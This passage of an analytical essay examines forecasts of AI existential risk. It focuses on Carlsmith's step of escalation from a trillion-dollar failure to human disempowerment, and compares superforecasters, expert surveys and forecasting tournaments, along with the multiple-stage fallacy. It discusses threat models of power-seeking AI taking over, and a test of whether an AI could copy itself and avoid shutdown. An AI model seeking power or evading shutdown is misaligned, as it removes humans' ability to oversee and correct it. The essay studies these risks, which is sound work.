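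Experts and non-experts gave similar estimates for step 5, with medians of 13.5 and 15 percent, leaving out Non-expert 8, who gave no exact figure. They differed widely on the neighboring steps. The experts thought alignment harder, with a median of 65 percent on step 3 against the non-experts' 40, but they put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 13.5 percent, against the non-experts' 40. Perhaps people who know more about AI are more confident that developers will catch a dangerous system in time. With ten or eleven people in each group, a couple of unusual answers could also account for much of the difference.

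### What some of the answers may mean

The answers to step 6 raise a doubt about the answers to step 5. Six of the ten experts gave at most a 20 percent chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and Expert 1 gave 0.1 percent. The non-experts' median estimate was 96.5 percent.

A forecaster could hold such a view consistently, as Aschenbrenner did with his 50 percent for step 6. But one in a thousand is far lower, and it looks more like an estimate of the chance that the whole story comes true, which the anonymous computer scientist may also have given. A forecaster who made that mistake at step 6 could easily have made it at step 5 too.

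The forecasts give this some support. Eight forecasters, counting Non-expert 8, gave step 6 at most 20 percent. Their median on step 5 was under 3 percent, while the other thirteen had a median of 20 percent, half of Carlsmith's figure. Not all eight misread the question, and some may simply be optimistic about AI in general. Still, the first-round median of 13.5 percent probably mixes two kinds of answer, and the true conditional figure for these forecasters could be somewhat higher. The same goes for the 5 percent, since the final median for step 6 was lower still.

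The 2070 deadline may also have lowered the forecasters' answers. If APS systems arrived in 2065, they would have only five years to do a trillion dollars of damage and then take over, so a forecaster who expected disaster by 2090 could still give both a low chance. The forecasters' final medians for the arrival of AGI were 12 percent by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. The first two imply that if AGI comes by 2070, there is a 70 percent chance that it comes after 2043. APS systems are not the same as AGI, and the forecasters gave them a much higher chance of arriving by 2070, 80 percent. But anyone who expects APS systems late in the period has reason to give low answers to steps 4 and 5, even if they think the systems are dangerous. Carlsmith had the same deadline, so it explains part of the gap between his estimate and theirs only if he expected the systems sooner.

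### A second question with a later deadline

The supplementary question about catastrophe dropped the 2070 deadline and the division into steps. Forecasters assumed that AGI would exist by 2070 and estimated the chance that losing control of it would, by 2200, either drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future potential. The final median was 6 percent.

The superforecasters' answers about Carlsmith's chain were much lower when put on a comparable basis. Dividing their direct estimate of 1 percent by their 80 percent chance of APS systems gives about a 1.25 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems arrive, roughly a fifth of the 6 percent. The supplementary question's later date explains some of the difference, since it leaves 130 years or more for things to go wrong. That question also covered catastrophes not preceded by a trillion-dollar disaster, and any loss of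 control, including one not caused by AI systems seeking power. Assuming AGI may also imply more danger than assuming APS systems, some of which are too weak to threaten anyone.

Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply an 8 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems arrive. The superforecasters' 6 percent by 2200 is not far below that, even though they put escalation at 5 percent and he put it at 40. The two estimates of catastrophe are further apart than they look, because his figure for 2200 would be higher. Even so, the superforecasters' view of the overall danger seems to depend a good deal on which question they answer. It would be a mistake to treat 5 percent as their opinion of AI risk in general, because they gave a slightly higher chance to catastrophe when the question did not assume that a disaster had already happened.

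### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith had changed his own estimates somewhat, but not much, by the time he published the results. David Mathers, commenting on the post, thought it deserved more attention. Organizations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, regard work on AI risk as one of the best uses of their money. Mathers saw the project as mostly an outside check on that belief.

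Carlsmith said that the written arguments he had engaged with so far had not persuaded him, but he conceded that a forecaster's skill may not show in their arguments. Two people can agree on all the considerations and disagree about how much each one weighs, and he suspected that successful forecasters might have their greatest advantage in judging the weights. Such judgment is hard to put into words, especially when the number is the median of a group whose members had different reasons. If he is right, the lack of new arguments in the reviews is weaker evidence against the 5 percent estimate than it might seem.

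He was also unsure how far to defer to the superforecasters' numbers when their reasons did not convince him, particularly on long-term questions, where they have less of a record. They earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which let them learn from their mistakes. Step 5 may not resolve until 2070, and if humanity is disempowered, there may be nobody to score the forecasts.

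Some critics argue that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests, and that their opinion in this field should count for almost nothing. Others reply that predicting what AI will do to the world also takes an understanding of regulation and of how quickly people adopt new technology, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these areas. Escalation depends partly on how governments respond to a disaster, which is the sort of question on which superforecasters made their name, and partly on what an APS system could do to resist those governments, which is a technical question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

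Carlsmith's remaining reason was that he already knew many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, and had allowed for this in his estimates. He still reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower numbers had to reduce it, or he would be counting only the evidence that suited him. How much they should reduce it depends on how strongly he had expected lower numbers.

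Suppose, for example, that a person puts the risk at 10 percent, is 75 percent confident that the superforecasters' estimate will be lower, and would go up to 13 percent if it were not. The person's present estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. So the person must drop to 9 percent if the superforecasters' estimate is lower, because 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 13 = 10. If the chances had been even, the drop would have been to 7 percent. Carlsmith had made no forecast in advance, but thought he would have considered a lower result more likely than not. He also said that financial markets and academic economists do not seem to expect AI to produce explosive growth soon, and that this and the superforecasters' numbers together had made him rather more skeptical of his own reasoning on the subject.

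He was least inclined to defer on step 6, where the superforecasters' final median was 40 percent and his own figure was 95. That step seemed to him largely a matter of ethics, and people with excellent records of forecasting elections and wars may have no special insight into ethics. Replacing his 95 percent with 40 and keeping his other figures would cut his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 5.1 to 2.2 percent, but it would not change his estimate of the chance that humans lose control.

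## What multiplying the stages does to the result

Unlike the earlier reviewers, the superforecasters were asked in their survey whether multiplying their six answers gave a total significantly different from the one they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. The wording, which Carlsmith published with the results, listed two possible mistakes: not fully assuming that the earlier steps had happened, and avoiding probabilities close to 0 or 1.

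If each factor is the correct conditional probability, the product is exactly the chance that all six steps happen. People accept this but disagree about whether forecasters can estimate those probabilities correctly, and about how much of the danger lies outside the six steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50 percent chance, and six halves multiply to about 1.6 percent. Once Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of getting through the last two. Silver's figures implied 25 percent. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, took this as a clear case of a general error, in which somebody splits an event into stages, multiplies, and ends up with far too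 small a number. He gave three causes:

- People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened. Silver was probably picturing Trump as he looked in August 2015, and not a Trump who had already won the early contests.
- People overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat optional stages as required.
- People prefer moderate probabilities. With enough stages, that preference can shrink any total toward zero, and a motivated skeptic will be tempted to add more.

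A forecaster would have needed to put the last two stages at about 90 and 80 percent to match the markets, and Yudkowsky thought those figures would have sounded wildly overconfident. He said he never reasoned by multiplying stages like this and advised others not to.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can change the total a lot. If each of six steps has a 95 percent chance, the total is 74 percent, but a forecaster who cautiously writes 80 percent for each gets 26 percent. The same caution can make the total too high when one step is nearly impossible. If escalation has a 1 percent chance and a forecaster writes 10 percent, their total is ten times too high, assuming their other estimates are accurate.

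Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's calculation about cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier ones, and that he could see only one plausible route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the total had passed a threshold he chose before doing the calculation. But he agreed that imagining several surprising events is a poor substitute for having seen them happen, and that this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

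Kaufman still thought the method was good because it makes people think through the steps. He pointed to businesses that estimate what share of potential customers gets through each stage on the way to a purchase, and said that multiplying those shares works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can measure the third stage by counting people who have already passed the second, so its figures are automatically conditional. Forecasters have no such data for a world that has been through a trillion-dollar AI disaster. They have to imagine one, which Kaufman admitted was hard.

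A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's own numbers to show why. By those numbers, the chance that a company would freeze a person properly and keep them frozen was about 3 percent. Anyone who saw that happen would be very surprised and would look for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case, most of the later obstacles would be smaller too.

### A disaster as evidence

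The same reasoning applies to steps 4 and 5. Suppose, as an invented example, that institutions respond well to AI problems in half of possible worlds and badly in the other half, and that nobody knows which kind we live in.

| Institutions | High-impact failure | Escalation, given a failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond well | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Respond badly | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| *Average* | 60% | 40% | 33% |

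In this example, good and bad institutions are equally likely. A high-impact failure has a 90 percent chance of happening if institutions are bad and a 30 percent chance if they are good. A failure then has a 70 percent chance of escalating if institutions are bad and a 10 percent chance if they are good. Multiplying the averages, 60 and 40 percent, gives 24 percent, which is too low because failures happen more often where escalation is also more likely. Of every 60 failures, 45 happen under bad institutions, so a failure raises the chance that institutions are bad from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of escalation after a failure is therefore 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55 percent, and the chance of both events is 60 percent of that, or 33 percent.

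The right answer to step 5 in this example is 55 percent. An answer of 40 percent ignores what a trillion-dollar disaster would reveal about the world. Carlsmith's figures for the two steps, 65 and 40 percent, look similar, but he partly accounted for what the disaster would reveal, since that was why he called the situation dire. Readers can't check whether he accounted for it enough, because he gave no figure for escalation without the condition.

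Ignoring the evidence can also make an estimate too high. Suppose the uncertainty is about the AI systems rather than the institutions. In half of possible worlds, the systems are clumsy and have a 90 percent chance of causing a trillion-dollar failure, but a failure has only a 10 percent chance of escalating. In the other half, they are careful and act only when they expect to win, so the chance of a failure is 30 percent and the chance that it escalates is 70 percent. The averages are still 60 and 40 percent, which multiply to 24 percent, but the true chance of both events is 15 percent. Because a failure makes it more likely that the systems are clumsy, the right answer to step 5 is 25 percent.

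*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that multiplying stages systematically underestimates quantities such as the chance of an AI takeover. That would be true if bad institutions were the main link between the stages, but arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee it. Grossi (2025) also corrects upward in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a model that treats humanity's protections as successive layers. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to each other, someone with no reason to favor one outcome over another should think catastrophe more likely than it first seems.

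### Which outcome needs more to go right

In 2021, Carlsmith gave three cautions about his own method that correspond closely to Yudkowsky's causes. First, it may be hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. Second, adding premises tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Third, the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false, so Carlsmith called his estimates lower bounds. He added that a short argument can also mislead, because a single premise may hide several things that all have to happen. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he said he did not think the solution was to stop splitting claims into parts.

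In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 percent for the three-step version, which multiply to about 77 percent. He suspected this quick estimate was a bit low, partly because he had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen without all three steps.

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares also objected that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Suppose people survive only if researchers learn to align APS systems, all the leading developers use what they learn, governments stop everybody else, and the arrangement lasts. If each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is 24 percent. Giving 70 percent to each of Carlsmith's six steps results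 in a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. The same moderate answers lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome the forecaster splits into steps.

Lifland has a similar objection about "win conditions". He wrote in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this framing might have biased Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers toward low estimates. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about the opposite bias. If someone lists ten independent ways to lose control and gives each a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 65 percent. If the right figure for each is 2 percent, the chance of at least one is 18 percent.

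Step 5 fits both descriptions. In Carlsmith's view, a lasting correction would have to change at least one of the conditions behind the disaster. That gives humanity several chances, but each change would need many people to act well. Neither way of splitting the question is neutral, and if a forecaster tries both and gets very different answers, their estimate is unstable.

### Comparing products with direct estimates

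If multiplying distorts people's views, the product of their stage estimates should differ from the overall estimate they give directly. Most of the earlier reviewers' answers can't test this, because their stated overall estimates roughly equal those products.

Kokotajlo is an exception, because his six answers multiply to 44 percent but he put the overall chance at 65 percent. He raised doubts about multiplying, which may explain part of the gap. But even with 100 percent for every step except the arrival of APS systems (77 percent) and the difficulty of alignment (75 percent), the product would be only 58 percent. To reach 65 percent, he must have thought one of those two steps likelier than he said, or counted catastrophes outside the chain.

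The superforecasters' first-round answers to Good Judgment give a larger sample. Twelve of the 21 stated totals match the product of that person's six answers, allowing for rounding. These forecasters either saw no bias to correct or simply multiplied. Four others clearly differ:

| Forecaster | Six answers multiplied | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
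| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The gap between Non-expert 1's stated total and the product of their stage estimates is about the size that a mild version of the fallacy would produce. Non-expert 6's gap goes in the opposite direction. The two experts' gaps are far too large for a mild version to produce. Expert 4's stated total, for example, is about 700 times the product.

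Both experts gave the same number for step 5 as for their total. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that they read step 5 as asking for the overall chance of disempowerment, without assuming a disaster. Expert 9's answers would then make sense. The first four multiply to a 27 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure, so a 15 percent overall chance of disempowerment would mean that about 55 percent of such failures lead to disempowerment. The 15 percent published for step 5 would then be far below what this expert believed.

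The explanation doesn't work for Expert 4, whose first four answers give only a 2.4 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure. Disempowerment that follows such a failure can't be more likely than the failure itself. Expert 4 must have misread other conditions too, or thought that most of the risk of disempowerment doesn't depend on such a failure.

#### Why medians don't multiply

The superforecasters' final medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2 percent, while the median of their direct estimates was 1 percent. This gap alone doesn't show that splitting the question into steps lowers the total, because in the first round the step medians multiplied to 0.9 percent and the median total was 0.3 percent.

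Multiplying a group's median answers for each step can give a higher or lower figure than the group's median total, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters estimate the two steps of an argument. One answers 90 and 20 percent, another 20 and 90, and the third 90 and 90. The median for each step is 90, and the medians multiply to 81 percent. But the forecasters' own totals are 18, 18 and 81 percent, so the median total is 18. If the third forecaster answers 20 and 20 instead, the medians multiply to 4 percent, while the median total is still 18. This effect could explain the entire fivefold gap in the final round. Some of the gap could also come from forecasters misreading the condition attached to a step, since they may still give a sensible overall estimate.

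### Losing control without the disaster

Carlsmith's examples of catastrophes outside his chain include power-seeking by systems built out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and by systems too limited to count as APS. Soares thought most of the extra risk came from people unintentionally deploying systems that were not attractive to deploy. These cases skip one of the first three steps, so leaving them out makes the whole-chain total too low but doesn't directly affect step 5.

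The most important omission here is disempowerment without a trillion-dollar disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute catastrophe. People might hand more and more important decisions to AI systems, until their institutions depend on those systems and they have no realistic way to take the decisions back. Such a loss belongs in this comparison only if the systems were seeking power in ways their makers did not intend, because a society could also lose control by delegation alone.

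Separating the two routes takes a formula with two terms. Assume steps 1 to 3, and let *T* stand for the trillion-dollar failure and *L* for permanent loss of control. Then

P(*L*) = P(*T*) × P(*L* | *T*) + P(no *T*) × P(*L* | no *T*)

The combined step is only the part of the formula before the plus sign. For Carlsmith it is 26 percent. If he thought there was a 10 percent chance of losing control without the disaster, the rest of the formula would add 0.35 × 10, or 3.5 points. The superforecasters' combined step is 1.25 percent. Because they gave the disaster only a 25 percent chance, even a 2 percent chance of losing control without it would add 0.75 × 2, or 1.5 points, and more than double their total. The combined step is therefore least informative about the overall estimates of people who think the disaster is unlikely.

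### A simulation with uncertainty at every step

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an FTX Future Fund essay contest, health economist Alex Bates argued that even careful estimates mislead if they use a single number for each step. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, including 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's but dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that AGI exists, and separated out catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI to cause. The average answer for escalation was 57 percent overall and 76 percent among the self-described experts.

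The average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7 percent, while the average direct estimate of the total was 23.2 percent. For the experts, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. These gaps are modest and could arise partly without any bias, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has detected alien civilizations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. Low products are common because one very low answer is enough to make the product low. For example, four answers of 60 percent, one of 10 percent and one of 100 percent multiply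 to 1.3 percent.

Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and he gave 1.6 percent as his headline figure. He calculated it by converting the totals to odds and taking their geometric mean, which means multiplying all n values together and taking the nth root. Small values have a lot of influence on this kind of average.

In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the contest objected that the ordinary average of the same totals was 9.65 percent. The commenter imagined a bet with an equal chance of having either a 1 percent or a 49 percent probability of winning. The overall chance of winning is 25 percent, so the bet is worth taking if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent, which would lead someone to refuse the bet. Another commenter defended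 the geometric mean as a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, though not one that deserved much confidence. Bates replied that he wasn't strongly attached to either average and cared mainly about the spread of the results.

The objection is right about decisions, because anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the ordinary average of its probability across the worlds they might be in. Uncertainty about each step does not by itself lower this average. If the draws for different steps are independent, the average total equals the product of the average answers, so it should have been 18.7 percent here. The reported average is about half that, so Bates must have treated the answers differently in the two calculations.

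The random draws also break the links between one person's answers. The computer may combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of escalation, although few people hold both. If people who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about the others, mixing their answers lowers the average overall estimate, as multiplying the averages did in the example with good and bad institutions.

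Bates also compared the simulated worlds where the risk was under 3 percent with those where it was over 35 percent. Escalation was among the steps that best distinguished the two groups, with a dividing line at about 50 percent. He advised funders to study whether humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources. In an earlier draft of the essay, he had instead emphasized whether alignment would be easy.

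## Surveys and forecasting tournaments that asked about the same outcome

Alex Bates's respondents worked through Carlsmith's steps one at a time. Most other groups have given a single probability for a whole catastrophe, without assuming that misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Nobody can read a figure for escalation directly off such a total, but the total does limit what the figure can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems could take over only by way of Carlsmith's steps. Then

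chance of takeover = P(1–4) × P(5 | 1–4)

A forecaster's figure for escalation can't be lower than their figure for takeover, because P(1–4) can't be more than 1. Someone who gives takeover 25 percent must give escalation at least 25 percent. The same is true of a group's median, because it is true of each member. The minimum is lower if some takeovers happen without a trillion-dollar disaster. If such takeovers make up 5 of the 25 percentage points, the minimum is 20 percent.

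A low total estimate gives almost no information about the chance of escalation. The software engineer among Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, put the total at 2 percent but step 5 at 90 percent.

### Forecasters who had discussed Carlsmith's report

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters, most of whom joined because of strong records on public forecasting sites. Most had at least read Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Eli Lifland, a founder of the team and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, then asked them for the probability of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". Eleven people answered, and their combined estimate was 25 percent (Samotsvety 2022).

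The question mentions APS systems but isn't conditional on anyone building them. Its only condition is that no other catastrophe comes first, so the 25 percent estimate is close to a total risk. That estimate implies at least a 25 percent chance of escalation, five times the figure from Good Judgment's superforecasters.

The forecasters' answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds, the same kind of average Bates used. Five of the eleven forecasters had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and their combined estimate was 14 percent. The forecasters had no time to write down their reasons, so readers can't tell whether the low answers came from doubts about APS systems, alignment or escalation. When a reader of the forum version, *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, asked how uncertain the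 forecasters were about their own numbers, Lifland said his 35 percent could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 percent after more thought.

The group's other answers can be used to remove some of the earlier steps from the total. The group gave an 81 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes the economy, would arrive by 2100. If takeover requires transformative AI, and transformative AI and APS systems would arrive together, the chance of takeover once they exist is the 25 percent total divided by 81 percent, or about 31 percent.

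To get from the 31 percent to the combined step, we would also need the group's figures for strong incentives and hard alignment, which it did not publish. Substituting other people's figures gives very different answers. The superforecasters' final medians for those two steps multiply to 52 percent, which makes the combined step 59 percent. Carlsmith's multiply to 32 percent, which makes it 97 percent. We therefore can't reasonably take the conversion past the 31 percent.

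Samotsvety also gave a 38 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. The estimate covers every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, including human misuse, and has no deadline for the catastrophe. Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future, attributed roughly four-fifths of the group's overall AI risk to takeover, which matches 31 divided by 38.

Another reader wondered why forecasts on Metaculus, a site open to anyone, gave only a 2 to 2.5 percent chance of AI catastrophe. Lifland replied that probably fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report, and that the site encourages shallow forecasts on many questions.

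### AI researchers and safety specialists

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 they gave each respondent one of three similar questions about extinction. Here they are with the share of people who answered 10 percent or more:

- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species": 47 percent of 1,321 people.
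- The chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome: 51 percent of 661 people.
- A variant of the question about AI advances, new that year: 41 percent of 655 people.

The median answer was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for the other two. Loss of control can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances overall, because it is one of the ways those advances could cause them. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to picture. But the medians exaggerate the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10. The share of respondents answering 10 percent or more was 51 percent for loss of control and 47 percent for the broader question, which was enough of a difference to double the median.

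The loss-of-control question is closer to Carlsmith's endpoint than the tournaments' questions are, because it counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. However, it has no deadline, isn't conditional on earlier events, and doesn't mention power-seeking. If every loss of control went through Carlsmith's six steps, the median answer would imply at least a 10 percent chance of escalation. Dividing that answer by the chance of steps 1 to 3 would give the combined step a 24 percent chance using the superforecasters' medians, or 48 percent using Carlsmith's. The researchers gave neither estimate.

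Respondents' answers to another question suggest that some of their doubt concerns an earlier step in the argument, whether AI systems would seek power at all. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

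All respondents also answered a separate question, which assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome. For "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the median was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent, down from a mean of 14 percent in the 2022 survey, and 38 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. Lifland gives such surveys little weight because researchers' answers about AI have depended heavily on wording. In 2023 they expected that machines could do every *task* by 2047 but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

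Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different survey, whose typical respondent was a junior AI professional. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from machines of that kind above 10 percent.

The answers are higher still among people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question included causes other than AI, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom attend such meetings. Respondents' comments also showed that they understood disempowerment differently.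 One put extinction below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, and that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if there were no humans like today's.

### Tournaments that counted deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe that killed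 at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent.

Many forecasters gave low figures for extinction because killing the last few thousand people would be very difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes with no contact with the outside world. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These are good reasons to expect survivors, but not to expect people to avoid disempowerment, because the survivors, like Carlsmith's chimpanzees, would have lost control of their future.

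Other arguments bear on escalation. Some forecasters expected the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries to attack an AI trying to seize chip factories and mines. Others thought that an AI could release an engineered pathogen, or that people would hand over critical systems for efficiency. The Institute did not ask for a separate probability that either side would win such a struggle.

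After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters then put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, while the experts put it at 6 and 7 percent. On the same assumption, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of any loss of control that ruined humanity's future at 6 percent by 2200. If the two groups of superforecasters held similar views, extinction accounted for about half the danger they saw after AGI. The comparison is rough because the tournament's extinction question included deliberate misuse and Good Judgment's question did not.

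The participants' background material listed earlier estimates, most of them 5 percent, and one participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had reused Carlsmith's structure with their own numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. A reader pointed out in the comments that in the Institute's separate survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on forecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

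### Concerned and skeptical forecasters together

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a study of eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were skeptical, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the two sides debated online and in video calls, where each side had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

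The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but the definition was far narrower than Carlsmith's. It required extinction, or a collapse that left the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive in a rich economy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their answer partly for this reason, after deciding that takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as defined.

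| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest to highest | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4, rather than to the debate. These three had changed their view of how well institutions respond to AI, which is also a large part of the disagreement over step 5.

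Both groups expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, with median estimates of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. Assuming weaker AI could not cause a catastrophe, dividing the concerned group's 20 percent estimate of catastrophe by 88 percent gives a 23 percent chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. The same calculation gives 0.13 percent for the skeptics, so the groups disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI exists. If nearly all the danger comes from misaligned systems and follows Carlsmith's steps, 23 percent is also a rough lower bound on the concerned group's implied estimate of the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity.

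Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main reasons for the gap:

- The skeptics thought it would take much longer for AI to far surpass humans at everything that matters.
- They thought AI systems would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction.
- They thought killing everybody would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.
- They expected society to respond better to the dangers.

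The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. The skeptics put less trust in long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behavior would shift their views. One of the best short-range tests the participants found was whether evaluators would show by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the result would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups on average.

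The two groups were much closer when the Institute asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. The participants also estimated when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of disempowerment, though it could include a transfer of power that people intended and welcomed. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. A deadline of 2070 falls between these dates, so a forecaster could agree with Carlsmith about where AI is heading and still give a very low probability of disempowerment by 2070.

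### What might follow a smaller disaster

Two of the Institute's projects come closer to the form of step 5, because they include a harmful event that falls short of catastrophe.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. One was a "power-seeking behavior warning shot", in which, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has done something like hacking, manipulating people or taking control of money or weapons. The experts' average estimate for extinction was 17 percent before they assumed any such event, and the researchers calculated how much each event would change it.

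This question differs from step 5 in both its condition and its outcome. The condition's threshold is five million dollars, 1/200,000 of Carlsmith's trillion, and the developers may well have succeeded in shutting the system down. The outcome is again a population below 5,000. An estimate conditional on this event is therefore closer to one conditional on Carlsmith's warning shots, which come before step 4. The eight superforecasters who rated the questions found one event most informative: AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual. That nearly describes a world that has reached step 4 and is failing at correction. The superforecasters made many of these judgments in a minute or less.

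The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest group figures, from the May and June 2026 round. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts put the chance by 2050 of a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 1 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 5 percent if it progressed rapidly.

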